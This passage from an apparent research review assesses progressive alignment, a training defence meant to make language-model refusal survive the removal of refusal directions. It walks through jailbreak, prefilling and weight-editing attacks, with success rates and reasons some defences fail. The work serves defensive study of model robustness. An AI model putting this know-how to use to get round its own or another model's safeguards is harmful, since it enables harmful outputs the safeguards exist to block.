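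Coalson and Hong don't specify which round's checkpoint they tested, so it is unclear how closely the test repeats the training. For their main results they kept whichever checkpoint had the lowest attack success on held-out prompts. If it was the tenth, the test matches the final round of training exactly. If it was the seventh, the model had been trained with only the first seven directions removed. The eighth would have come from a search of that model, and the ninth and tenth from later versions of it. Removing the eighth would then be a harder test than anything in training, and continued refusal would be better evidence of redundancy.

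### The inactive directions

The first five directions appear in the trained Llama3-8B's activations when it reads harmful prompts. Their cosine similarity with the activations, averaged over layers, is 0.07 to 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the original model's difference-in-means direction. Directions six to ten have a similarity of about zero on these prompts. On benign Alpaca prompts, the average similarity over all ten directions is at most 0.03.

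Later rounds may have produced nonlinear mechanisms, as Coalson and Hong suggest, or the search may have failed and returned unimportant directions. The result could also come from how they prepared the directions for testing. The filter accepts a new direction even if it is almost a copy of an old one. Keeping only the part at right angles to the earlier directions would then remove nearly everything that made it a refusal direction, leaving a small remainder. Because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, this remainder would count as a full direction in the measurement and appear inactive.

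The sudden break after the fifth direction might also come from the choice of checkpoint, though this is only a guess. If Coalson and Hong tested the fourth round's checkpoint, the fifth direction would be the last one found in that model. The other five would come from later versions and might have no role in the one they tested.

Averaging over layers can also hide a direction that is active in only a few places. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so a direction with a similarity of 0.10 in three of them and zero in the rest would average less than 0.01.

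Eight of Llama3-8B's ten directions were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on benign ones. These must include at least three of the last five, which suggests that not all of the last five are completely inactive. Their differences in activity between harmful and benign prompts may be consistent but tiny, or the count may have used the whole directions, including their overlap with earlier ones. In either case, the similarity measurements support at most five active directions, and the addition test suggests that only about three of the ten have a strong effect.

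### Backup features and self-repair

Ordinary models also have fallbacks that appear only after something else is removed. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for features whose removal makes Gemma2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful prompts. They started with features close to the refusal direction and discarded those that didn't seem to matter. Removing the features they kept produced harmful answers to about 280 of 861 prompts on Gemma2-2B and about 600 on Llama-3.1-8B.

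Many of these features were inactive on the prompts tested, so removing them should have had no effect. But when Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, the number of harmful answers fell to 103 on Gemma2-2B and 372 on Llama-3.1-8B. They inferred that removing the active features had activated dormant ones that helped restore refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, they found that 74% of the dormant features did become active after the others were removed, nearly all of them at the beginning-of-text token.

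It is less certain that these dormant features are backup refusal features. Automatic descriptions linked about 31% of the ones in Llama-3.1-8B to punctuation or programming. Forcing the dormant features to stay active made Gemma2-2B refuse a question about meditation on the grounds that it was illegal. Doing the same in Llama-3.1-8B produced only garbled text that repeated "no".

Backups of this kind are not enough to make a model fail closed. Gemma2-2B has them, but ablating a single refusal direction at every layer still raises its attack success rate to 91%. The backups may write along the same direction, in which case the ablation would remove their output too. Progressive alignment could avoid this by training a fallback whose output lies outside the removed span.

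Prakash and colleagues also found that sets of features can depend heavily on each other. They used a statistical model of pairwise interactions to identify a second set related to the first. In Gemma2-2B, removing the first set switched off every feature in the second. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the second set switched off an average of 12% of the active features in the first and weakened the rest by 81%. Some of these features are probably stages of the same process, so counting features might overstate the number of separate mechanisms.

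Compensation after an ablation, known as self-repair, also makes it harder to measure how much a component normally contributes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent compensation is only the removal of an opposing effect that existed before the ablation. Suppose a feature adds 5 to a model's tendency to refuse, and a later component responds by subtracting 3. Ablating the feature removes both effects, so the total falls by only 2. This could look like a backup contributing 3, although no new source of refusal has appeared.

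The finding that Llama3-8B refuses with ten directions removed holds even if self-repair occurs, but self-repair makes it harder to infer what the backup does when those directions haven't been removed. A backup that switches on only after complete removal might stay off when a jailbreak just weakens the main directions. The model would then refuse under ablation but comply with the jailbreaks it was meant to resist.

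### Separate mechanisms may not be interchangeable

Another way to test for separate mechanisms is to remove each in turn and see whether the effects differ. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports such a test on Gemma2-9B. Removing 250 features aligned with one component of the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, but left refusals on prompts about the model itself at 100%. Removing 250 features aligned with another component cut refusals on prompts about the model to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Removing random features had no effect.

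This is good evidence that the two groups of features do different things, but the difference is partly one of wording. As rated by a language-model judge, the second removal mostly turned formal refusals into evasive answers, with little change in how much the model disclosed.

Mechanisms that handle different requests can't replace each other. If one detects violence and another detects fraud, losing either leaves the model open to that kind of request. Coalson and Hong suggest that extra refusal features may widen the range of concepts that their models treat as harmful, which would help them recognise disguised requests. That could improve safety considerably, but the mechanisms would be specialised and wouldn't back each other up. Splitting the removal results by type of request would show whether the training has produced specialised or redundant mechanisms.

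### Jailbreaks weaken the directions together

Redundancy helps most when the mechanisms fail at different times. Coalson and Hong measured how much jailbreak prompts lowered the activity of the first five directions in the trained Llama3-8B, compared with plain harmful requests. GCG lowered the activity of these directions by 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR lowered it by 53% to 58% for the first two directions and by 25% to 36% for the other three. In the original model, jailbreaks lowered the activity of the difference-in-means direction by 43% to 71%.

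The trained model's directions withstand the attacks better, and the attacks don't affect them all equally. But each of these attacks weakened all five directions at once, so the claim that jailbreaks can't suppress them simultaneously is true only if "suppress" means suppress completely.

This matters because features that weaken together provide much less protection than their number suggests. For example, the five directions that contribute 0.3 each total 1.5, which is above the 1.0 at which the model refuses. If a jailbreak weakens all of them by 36%, each contributes 0.192 and the total falls to 0.96, so the model complies even though every direction is still active. A single direction contributing 1.5 would also fall to 0.96, so the five directions protect no better than one when all are weakened equally.

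Shared weaknesses have an even larger effect on the chance that every mechanism fails. Suppose a model has five sufficient mechanisms, and a given jailbreak has a 20% chance of disabling each. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of losing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Now suppose that 10% of jailbreaks hide the harm so well that none of the five mechanisms responds. Each mechanism can still have an overall failure rate of 20%, but the chance of losing all five is slightly over 10%, more than 300 times higher.

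The rebuilt mechanisms could plausibly all fail when a request hides its harm. Coalson and Hong looked at examples of jailbreaks that still worked on their trained models, and in the PAIR example the model had failed to detect the harm implied by a disguised request.

We can't tell from the averages how often this happens. A 30% average drop could mean that every prompt weakens a direction by 30%, or that three prompts in ten switch it off completely and the rest have no effect. In the second case, it would matter greatly whether the same prompts switched off all five directions. Coalson and Hong could settle this by reporting how each prompt affects all five directions, using measurements they must already have taken.

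A large drop in the refusal direction's activity does not necessarily cause a jailbreak on this model either. AutoDAN lowered that activity by at least 43% in the original Llama3-8B but never succeeded against it. Before progressive alignment began, the model must therefore have had more activity than it needed to refuse, or another refusal mechanism. Gemma2-9B would be a better model for testing whether less suppression explains the improvement, because AutoDAN originally succeeded against it 81% of the time.

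### Removing safety neurons

Another test targets neurons, the individual units within a model's layers, rather than refusal directions. Earlier researchers found that switching off a small share of neurons can disable refusal. Coalson and Hong scored how much each neuron mattered on harmful and on benign prompts, then switched off those that scored highly only on harmful ones. By varying the cutoffs, they measured how much general accuracy an attacker would have to give up to reach a given attack success rate.

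Three of the four original models reached attack success rates of at least 85% with less than an 8% loss of accuracy. After progressive alignment, attack success did not exceed 85% until the loss of accuracy reached about 19%. The original Llama3-8B was already harder to break, reaching 88% after a 13% loss. Its trained version reached only 78% after a loss of nearly 25%.

This intervention, unlike the removal of all ten directions, was not used in training, so its result is better evidence that refusal has become harder to disable in general. The scoring may understate the improvement, because it counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the intervention, and a model that has lost a quarter of its accuracy may produce some replies too garbled to help anyone.

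Coalson and Hong take the result as a sign of greater redundancy. This is one good explanation, but greater overlap between refusal and ordinary abilities would have the same effect. If training moved a single refusal mechanism onto neurons that also support reading and reasoning, an attacker couldn't remove it without damaging those abilities, even though it had no backup. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by switching off one group of safety neurons at a time and checking whether any other group can sustain refusal.

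### Experiments that could establish sufficiency

The most direct experiment would leave one mechanism active at a time. Researchers would first have to remove all ten directions and keep finding and removing others until refusal collapsed, because the fallback outside the ten would otherwise remain active. They could then restore one direction at a time. If the model again refused harmful prompts while answering benign ones, that direction would be sufficient for refusal.

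A nonlinear fallback might prevent refusal from collapsing under this procedure. Researchers could avoid this problem by using harmless prompts, which shouldn't activate any refusal mechanism. They could set the component along one direction to its usual value for harmful prompts and leave everything else unchanged. This resembles the addition test but uses a strength that the model reaches by itself. If the model refused, the direction would be sufficient for refusal at its normal strength. If several directions passed this test, the shared core could still explain the result.

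Successful jailbreaks would test independence under realistic conditions. Coalson and Hong stopped one jailbreak on a model with augmented refusal training by restoring a single direction. They could repeat this on their progressively aligned models, restoring each of the first five directions separately. If each direction alone reliably restored refusal, the case for several sufficient mechanisms would be much stronger. If refusal returned only when several were restored together, the directions would be adding to a shared total.

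A fair comparison with the single-feature variant also needs an intervention that neither model was trained against. Researchers could search each finished model for ten new directions, using the same procedure and number of attempts, and remove them cumulatively. They could also add each direction and record which features become active in the following layers, to test whether the directions share a later bottleneck. If all ten activated the same small group of features, the obvious next attack would be to disable that group.

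## Resistance to jailbreaks and the cost to helpfulness

It is still unclear how many independent refusal mechanisms progressive alignment builds, but Coalson and Hong tested more directly whether it stops jailbreaks. They trained five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and attacked each with 200 harmful prompts from two standard collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. For the GCG attack on Qwen2.5-14B, they used only 100 prompts because GCG is slow.

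GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR each search for a prompt that works on a particular model, and Coalson and Hong ran these searches separately against every defended model. The other three attacks don't adapt to their target. HumanJailbreaks uses fixed templates, PAP rewrites the request using persuasion techniques from social science, and FlipAttack reverses the word order and adds an instruction to decode it.

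The four other defences were DeepRefusal, which removes one fixed refusal direction; latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs activations; augmented refusal training, which trains the model on harmful openings followed by refusals; and continuous adversarial training (CAT), which disturbs the vectors that represent input tokens.

### Attack success rates

Each cell gives the average success rate of the six attacks, in per cent, followed in brackets by the rate for the most successful one. The second number matters because an attacker can choose whichever method works best.

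| Model | Original | Augmented refusal training | CAT | LAT | DeepRefusal | Progressive alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2 (58.0) | 2.2 (9.0) | 8.8 (31.0) | 1.3 (6.0) | 1.9 (5.5) | 1.0 (4.0) |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9 (23.0) | 2.2 (8.5) | 3.0 (15.5) | 2.0 (5.5) | 1.8 (5.5) | 0.5 (1.5) |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9 (89.5) | 2.6 (8.0) | 3.4 (15.5) | 3.3 (15.0) | 2.5 (13.0) | 1.1 (3.0) |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5 (82.0) | 39.6 (82.0) | 6.6 (23.0) | 3.2 (17.5) | 7.4 (26.0) | 4.6 (21.5) |
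| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5 (61.0) | 9.0 (43.0) | 1.0 (3.5) | 0.6 (2.5) | 2.7 (11.0) | 1.1 (3.0) |

Progressive alignment had an average attack success rate of 1.6% across all five models, compared with 2.1% for LAT, 3.3% for DeepRefusal, 4.5% for CAT and 11.1% for augmented refusal training. It had the lowest average on three models. LAT had a lower average on Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, and CAT's was also slightly lower on Qwen2.5-14B.

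Coalson and Hong used a bootstrap to test which differences could be chance. They redrew the set of prompts 10,000 times, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and recalculated the averages. Progressive alignment's lead over DeepRefusal, CAT and augmented refusal training was statistically significant. Its lead over LAT was 0.44 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a lead of 0.89 points to a deficit of 0.002. This lead was not statistically significant after adjustment for the four comparisons (p = 0.051). The bootstrap doesn't account for variation between training runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

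Nearly all of the difference between progressive alignment and LAT comes from two attacks. PAIR succeeded 2.3% of the time on average against progressive alignment and 9.3% against LAT, while FlipAttack succeeded 5.0% of the time against progressive alignment and 0.2% against LAT. On the other four attacks, the average was 0.6% for progressive alignment and 0.7% for LAT. The ranking therefore depends on which attacks the test includes. Without PAIR, LAT would have the lower average, 0.6% compared with 1.5% for progressive alignment. Without FlipAttack, progressive alignment would have the lower average, 1.0% compared with 2.5% for LAT.

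The PAIR result is probably the more important of the two, because PAIR needs no access to the model's internals and produces fluent prompts that are hard to filter. Progressive alignment had the lowest PAIR success rate on all five models. On Gemma2-9B, its rate was 3.0%, compared with 17.5% for LAT, a gap far outside the margin of error. On Llama2-7B, its rate was 4.0%, compared with 5.5% for DeepRefusal, a difference of only three prompts.

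Progressive alignment had its worst result in the main test against FlipAttack on Gemma2-9B, where it reduced the attack's success rate from 82.0% to 21.5%. LAT and DeepRefusal both reduced it to zero. The weakness remained even though Coalson and Hong chose which round's checkpoint to keep partly by its resistance to FlipAttack.

They suggest that Gemma2-9B may be better than smaller models at decoding the reversed request. But the larger Qwen2.5-14B complied only 3.0% of the time, even though its original version had been nearly as vulnerable, at 61.0%, so they also suggest that Gemma2-9B may be an outlier. Measuring how far FlipAttack suppresses each of Gemma2-9B's ten refusal directions would be more informative. If it suppresses all of them, the rebuilt mechanisms share a weakness, but if several stay active and the model still complies, those directions are not sufficient for refusal.

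### The cost to helpfulness

The same models also answered the benign Alpaca and XSTest prompts and took MT-Bench, the conversation test, and the six tests of general accuracy. The averages over the five models were:

| Training | XSTest answered (%) | Alpaca answered (%) | MT-Bench | General accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 92.4 | 98.4 | 6.6 | 63.4 |
| Augmented refusal training | 58.8 | 96.8 | 4.9 | 55.4 |
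| CAT | 46.4 | 94.7 | 5.6 | 62.7 |
| LAT | 61.2 | 94.0 | 5.9 | 62.1 |
| DeepRefusal | 59.6 | 94.2 | 5.8 | 62.8 |
| Progressive alignment | 79.6 | 97.5 | 6.3 | 62.9 |

Coalson and Hong average the first two columns to get a benign compliance rate of 88.5% for progressive alignment and 70.5% to 77.8% for the other defences. This higher compliance is stronger evidence for the method than its small lead over LAT in resisting attacks. The LAT models refuse nearly twice as many of the XSTest prompts.

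The 88.5% figure, down from 95.4% for the original models, hides most of the remaining loss of helpfulness. It gives 50 XSTest prompts the same weight as 1,000 easy ones. On XSTest alone, the refusal rate rose from about 8% to 20%. The increase was largest on Gemma2-9B, which answered every XSTest prompt before training and 76% afterwards, and on Llama2-7B, which answered 72% before and 46% afterwards. DeepRefusal did better on Llama2-7B, which answered 60% of the prompts after that training. With only 50 prompts, a measured rate of 76% is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 86%.

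Training on other XSTest prompts may have given progressive alignment an advantage on this benchmark over methods that didn't use them. Its advantage also doesn't necessarily come from removing several directions. On Gemma2-2B, its compliance rate was about 30 points higher than DeepRefusal's. Training on the model's own replies seems to explain only about five of those points, and the benign loss probably explains much of the rest. Training DeepRefusal with the same benign loss and data would show how much of its over-refusal is avoidable.

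### A newer model

To see whether the results extend to a newer model, Coalson and Hong trained IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, released in 2026, with progressive alignment and with DeepRefusal. They tested GCG on 50 prompts and otherwise followed the main procedure.

| | Original | DeepRefusal | Progressive alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success (%) | 46.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| XSTest answered (%) | 94.0 | 38.0 | 100.0 |
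| Alpaca answered (%) | 99.5 | 91.8 | 99.5 |
| MT-Bench | 6.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

DeepRefusal resisted attacks better than progressive alignment, but most of its lead comes from the GCG attack, which succeeded on two of 50 prompts against DeepRefusal and five of 50 against progressive alignment. The models differed much more in helpfulness, with DeepRefusal answering 19 of 50 harmless XSTest prompts and the progressively aligned model answering all 50. Most developers would accept a slightly higher attack success rate to avoid refusing so many harmless requests.

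The two models that Coalson and Hong trained only with low-rank adaptation, Granite and Qwen2.5-14B, answered slightly more XSTest prompts after training than before. This supports their suggestion that training fewer parameters limits side effects such as over-refusal.

### Repeated attempts and disguised text

An attacker who can retry for free doesn't need a high success rate per attempt. Best-of-N jailbreaking makes thousands of random variations of a prompt, for instance by shuffling or capitalising letters, and counts the request as broken if any variation works. Coalson and Hong ran it on two models. After 7,200 variations per request, the attack success rates, in per cent, were:

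| Training | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 82 |
| Augmented refusal training | 58 | 12 |
| CAT | 22 | 48 |
| LAT | 20 | 10 |
| DeepRefusal | 24 | 8 |
| Progressive alignment | 14 | 12 |

Progressive alignment was the most robust on Llama2-7B but not on Gemma2-2B. The percentages are all even, which suggests the test used 50 requests, so the gap between 8% and 12% may be only two requests. The rates on both models are far above the 1.0% and 1.1% averages from the main test, so a defence that blocks nearly all single attempts can still fail on about one request in eight when an attacker keeps trying.

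Coalson and Hong also disguised requests by encoding them in Base64 or ROT13, two simple ways of scrambling text, or by deleting the vowels. Average attack success fell from 1.3% to 0.1% after training. The two encodings almost never worked on the original models, possibly because models of this size decode them poorly, so the drop shows little about the defence. Deleting vowels was a better test because it had worked 9.0% of the time on the original Llama3-8B, and it never worked on that model after training.

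### Prefilling

The method fails most clearly against prefilling, which Coalson and Hong tested by starting each reply with the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable opening and letting the model continue. Training reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%, averaged over the five models and all prefill lengths. After training, the rate was at most 5.5% on Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but it stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama3-8B, which accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 points.

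Jailbreak prompts succeeded against Llama3-8B only 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. It was also the model that kept refusing with all ten of its refusal directions removed. But putting a few words at the start of its reply makes it comply with most harmful requests.

The refusal loss offers a likely explanation. Written out token by token, it is

$$-\log f_\theta^{\,Q}(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log f_\theta^{\,Q}(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

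Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before token $t$, and in the training data it is always the beginning of a refusal. Removing refusal directions changes the activations but not this text. Training therefore teaches the model to start and continue a refusal with up to ten directions removed, but never to refuse after an agreeable opening.

Suppose a model has ten refusal mechanisms that use different directions. Each is sufficient alone to make the model refuse, but all ten affect only the choice of the first few tokens of the reply. The model still refuses after nine are removed, but an attacker who writes those first few tokens bypasses all ten, because none of them acts later in the reply.

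Experiments on other models support this account. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), prefilling the reply with a short agreeable opening cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals from 100 of 100 harmful prompts to three. The model still represented the prompts as harmful, as measured by a classifier that reads its activations at the end of the prompt. Kwon then added a direction representing harm back into the activations during the reply. Adding it over the first half, which covered the prefilled words and about seven more tokens, restored refusal in 42% of cases. Adding it over the second half restored refusal in only 6%, even at twice the strength.

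Kwon got better results by taking the average difference between the model's internal states when refusing and when complying, and adding it over the early part of the reply. This restored refusals in 74% of cases, while a random vector of the same length restored none. No single direction that Kwon tried captured the decision to refuse this well. So refusal can be spread over many directions and still fail within the same few tokens.

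Prefilling also seems to rely on a model's ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began, not just on disabling refusal. When Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from attending to the prefilled words, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. In the version of the model without safety training, the same change cut harmful continuations from 64% to 25%. That version had no trained refusal to disable, so the prefill must work largely through the tendency to continue the text, which extra refusal directions don't necessarily weaken.

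*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked signals for harmfulness and refusal token by token through prefilled replies. Both weakened as the prefill got longer, but only the refusal signal fell to the level typical of benign requests. If the mechanisms built by progressive alignment all fade like this, having several would help little. But neither Kwon nor Yang and colleagues tested a progressively aligned model, and most of Kwon's experiments used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

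The explanation is also incomplete. The same objective produced strong resistance to prefilling on three of the five models, and Coalson and Hong don't explain why. Those models might do worse against longer prefills. The longest prefill tested was 25 tokens of an opening sentence, but an attacker could supply several sentences of a harmful answer. Longer prefills were more successful in both *Beyond Surface Alignment* and Qi and colleagues' experiments.

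Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need explicit training against prefilling. Harmful openings in DeepRefusal's training data nearly eliminated successful prefilling attacks on Llama3-8B, so they might help progressive alignment too. But nobody seems to have measured how adding them would affect progressive alignment's low rate of over-refusal.

### How far to trust the judge

All these attack success rates depend on an automated judge. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the HarmBench judge with human labels on 596 replies. The judge flagged 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Gao suggests correcting for this by multiplying an attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful (0.835 here). This would lower progressive alignment's rate from 1.64% to 1.37%.

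That correction is probably too small for a well-defended model, because a judge's precision falls when fewer replies are harmful. Suppose a judge catches every harmful reply and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If half of 1,000 replies are harmful, it flags 500 correctly and five wrongly, so its precision is 99%. If only 10 are harmful, it flags those 10 and about 10 harmless ones, so its precision is 50%. At attack success rates of 1% or 2%, judging errors could account for much of the measured rate and easily exceed the 0.44-point gap between progressive alignment and LAT.

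Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found many such errors. They collected 6,642 replies to harmful requests that one automated judge had flagged, and human labellers counted only 1,437 of them as harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges, including HarmBench's, did little better than chance. The researchers had already left out easy cases, such as plain refusals, so this result doesn't show how often judges are wrong overall. Still, a flagged reply is weak evidence of a successful jailbreak.

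The problem is worst for repeated sampling, where a single false alarm among thousands of replies counts as a success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 50,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 7,200 attempts is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{7{,}200} \approx 13\%$$

This is about the rate that Coalson and Hong measured for progressive alignment in the Best-of-N test. The true rate could therefore be much lower than 12% or 14%. Schwinn and colleagues found that judge errors inflated the success rate of Best-of-N attacks in particular.

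Judging errors may affect some defences more than others, because defences change how a model writes. When GCG succeeded against models trained with progressive alignment, they often began to comply and then went back to refusing, and the judge still counted the examined cases as successful attacks. Models trained with CAT sometimes produced garbled refusals. Schwinn and colleagues did not test adversarially trained models, so it is unknown how the judge handles such replies.

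Coalson and Hong considered comprehensive human labelling infeasible, but a person could check just the flagged replies in a day or two. Across GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and FlipAttack, the published rates work out to 92 flagged replies for progressive alignment and 116 for LAT, or 208 in total. This check would miss harmful replies that the judge failed to flag, but those are probably the rarer error, based on Gao's figures.

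### Untested attacks and models

GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR adapt their prompts to the defended model, but they are general-purpose attacks run with default settings. None was designed to exploit how progressive alignment works, for example by searching for prompts that suppress all the known refusal directions at once. Tailored attacks have often broken defences that had earlier tested well. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success near zero. As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a tailored attack on progressive alignment or a replication of its results.

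Coalson and Hong also did not test simpler attacks, such as putting requests into the past tense or translating them into another language. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, report that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to both. They argue that the training prompts cover too little of the variety in real requests. Progressive alignment could share this weakness, because it varies the model's activations a great deal but uses the same 5,000 harmful prompts in every round. Coalson and Hong did not test attacks that build up over several turns of conversation either.

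The models are also small, and apart from Granite they date from 2023 and 2024. Coalson and Hong left out models trained to reason at length before answering, and note that such training may produce different refusal mechanisms, including nonlinear ones. Because reasoning models write so much text before answering, a refusal mechanism that works only in the first few tokens might stop working before the answer begins.

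## Resistance to attackers who can change the weights

Someone who has downloaded a model can remove its refusal direction and keep the edited copy, rather than relying on a prompt to weaken that direction. This attacker is harder to stop, partly because the developer has to finish the defence before releasing the model, whereas the operator of a hosted chatbot can filter requests, limit repeated attempts and close accounts. The attacker can estimate a new refusal direction on the finished model, so a defence that only moves refusal to a different direction won't help. They can also choose among layers and retry without limit, and they need to succeed only once because they can publish the result. Community members have already used a single automated removal tool to make more than 5,000 models, according to *INSEP*.

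Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the downloadable model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3, 2026. An attacker who removes a downloadable model's refusals can therefore now get nearly the best capabilities available.

Kuo and colleagues measured how much it helps an attacker to choose among weight edits and retry. They attacked a version of Llama3.1-8B trained with SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. On HarmBench, one edit picked at random succeeded on 5% of requests. With all 96 edits available, at least one worked on 93% of requests. An attacker who first compares the edits on other requests needs far fewer. The top edit from that comparison succeeded on 8% of requests, but the top five together reached 90%.

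### New directions on progressively aligned models

Coalson and Hong estimated new refusal directions on four of their finished models, once with difference-in-means and once with RDO, and removed each from the activations, which is equivalent to removing it from the weights. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on average, compared with 75.4% on the unmodified models.

An attacker would use whichever direction worked better. The higher of the two attack success rates for each model, in per cent, was:

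| Training | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 60.0 |
| Augmented refusal training | 6.5 | 16.0 | 4.5 | 42.5 |
| CAT | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| LAT | 7.0 | 51.5 | 56.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 2.5 | 37.5 | 22.0 | 9.0 |
| Progressive alignment | 1.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Attacks on the progressively aligned models succeeded in 40 of 1,600 attempts (2.5%), and 34 of those successes came from removing the RDO direction from Llama3-8B. Removing the difference-in-means direction from the same model never worked, so a developer who tested only that estimator would have concluded that the model was safe from this kind of attack. The two estimators had done equally well on the unmodified Llama3-8B. Neither is always the better test, since on the LAT version of Llama3-8B, difference-in-means succeeded 51.5% of the time and RDO 23.5%.

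CAT and augmented refusal training did about as well as progressive alignment on Llama3-8B, although neither removes refusal directions during training. Surviving the loss of one new direction is therefore weak evidence that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Some of the resistance of those two defences may come from refusing more prompts of every kind, since they answered only 18% and 26% of the harmless XSTest prompts, respectively, while the progressively aligned version answered 92%. DeepRefusal and LAT, which kept more of the model's helpfulness, were much easier to break.

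These tests remove only one new direction at a time. An attacker could instead remove one, estimate another on the edited model and repeat, or remove several new directions together. Coalson and Hong report no test of either attack. They did remove the ten directions used in training together, but the model had been trained to refuse without those, so the result doesn't show whether it would resist either attack.

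The 17% could be close to the most an attacker can achieve, or far below it. Suppose an attacker had ten new directions, each of which unlocked 17% of requests when removed alone. If all ten unlocked the same requests, trying them one after another would still yield 17%. If their successes were statistically independent, at least one would work on about 84% of requests (1 − 0.83¹⁰). Removing all ten together might unlock even more. RDO's results also vary between runs, so another run might find a single direction that unlocks more than 17%.

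### Conflicting measurements of DeepRefusal

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie and colleagues estimated a new refusal direction on their DeepRefusal version of Llama3-8B, and removing it bypassed refusal on one of 500 requests (0.2%). Coalson and Hong bypassed refusal on 16.0% of 200 requests with difference-in-means and 37.5% with RDO. These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

The choice of estimator explains only part of the conflict. RDO can explain the increase from 16.0% to 37.5%, but the 0.2% and the 16.0% both came from difference-in-means. Xie and colleagues also tried two directions built with Wollschläger and colleagues' methods, and neither succeeded on any request. One was a weaker attack to begin with, succeeding only 46.8% of the time on the unmodified Llama3-8B, compared with 90.6% for the other and 93.0% for Coalson and Hong's RDO direction. Xie and colleagues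 don't specify whether they computed these two directions on the trained model or on the original. DeepRefusal would resist a direction from the original much more easily, because it trains the model against such a direction.

A simple explanation would be that Coalson and Hong had a stronger attack overall. The other models that both teams tested rule this out. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

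| Model and training | DeepRefusal's developers | Progressive alignment's developers, difference-in-means | Progressive alignment's developers, RDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, none | 92.5 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Llama3-8B, DeepRefusal | 0.2 | 16.0 | 37.5 |
| Llama3-8B, augmented refusal training | 77.7 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Llama3-8B, LAT | 91.0 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Llama2-7B, none | 90.4 | 66.5 | 63.5 |
| Llama2-7B, DeepRefusal | 36.9 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

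On Llama2-7B, the results for DeepRefusal conflict in the opposite direction, because its own developers broke the model 36.9% of the time and Coalson and Hong almost never broke it. Each team also found its own method more robust than a rival method that the other team rated highly.

The two teams may have attacked different trained models. Xie and colleagues trained the augmented refusal model on DeepRefusal's data, whereas Coalson and Hong used released models where they could and the original developers' code and settings otherwise. DeepRefusal's protection drops sharply when the ablation probability in training is lowered from 0.5 to 0.3, so a slightly weaker training run could lose much of that protection.

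The GCG results make undertraining a less likely explanation, though. On Llama3-8B, GCG succeeded 22% of the time at an ablation probability of 0.3 and 2% of the time at 0.5. Coalson and Hong measured 2.5% on their DeepRefusal version. The two teams' GCG rates on Llama2-7B are also close, at 6.0% and 5.5%. These similarities make the way each team picked its direction a more likely explanation.

Both teams had to pick one difference-in-means direction from many candidates, and a poor pick can make a vulnerable model look safe. Kuo and colleagues' figure rose from 8% with one edit to 90% with five, which shows how large this effect can be. Xie and colleagues may have made a poor pick on Llama3-8B, and Coalson and Hong on Llama2-7B, which would explain why the conflict reverses between models. Different requests or a stricter judge would more likely raise or lower all of one team's figures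 together. This explanation is still a guess, but the two teams could check it by exchanging models and reporting the best result over many candidate directions.

Until then, a cautious developer should use the higher figure for each model, because an attacker needs only one method that works. That makes DeepRefusal's attack success rate about 37% on both Llama3-8B and Llama2-7B, though each team's paper reports the high rate for only one of the two models. No second team has checked progressive alignment's 17%.

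### A benchmark of seven defences

In *INSEP*, Brugere and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far. They tested seven defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth is prefilling. The defences included ReFAT, ART, LAT and the researchers' own INSEP, which makes harmful and benign activations harder to tell apart along the refusal direction.

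They ranked the defences by a composite score:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{undefended}}}\right)$$

Harm is a classifier's 0-to-1 rating of how far the attacked model complied with harmful requests, averaged over the five attacks. Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that try to answer the question. The last factor is the fraction of its general knowledge score that the model keeps after the defence is applied.

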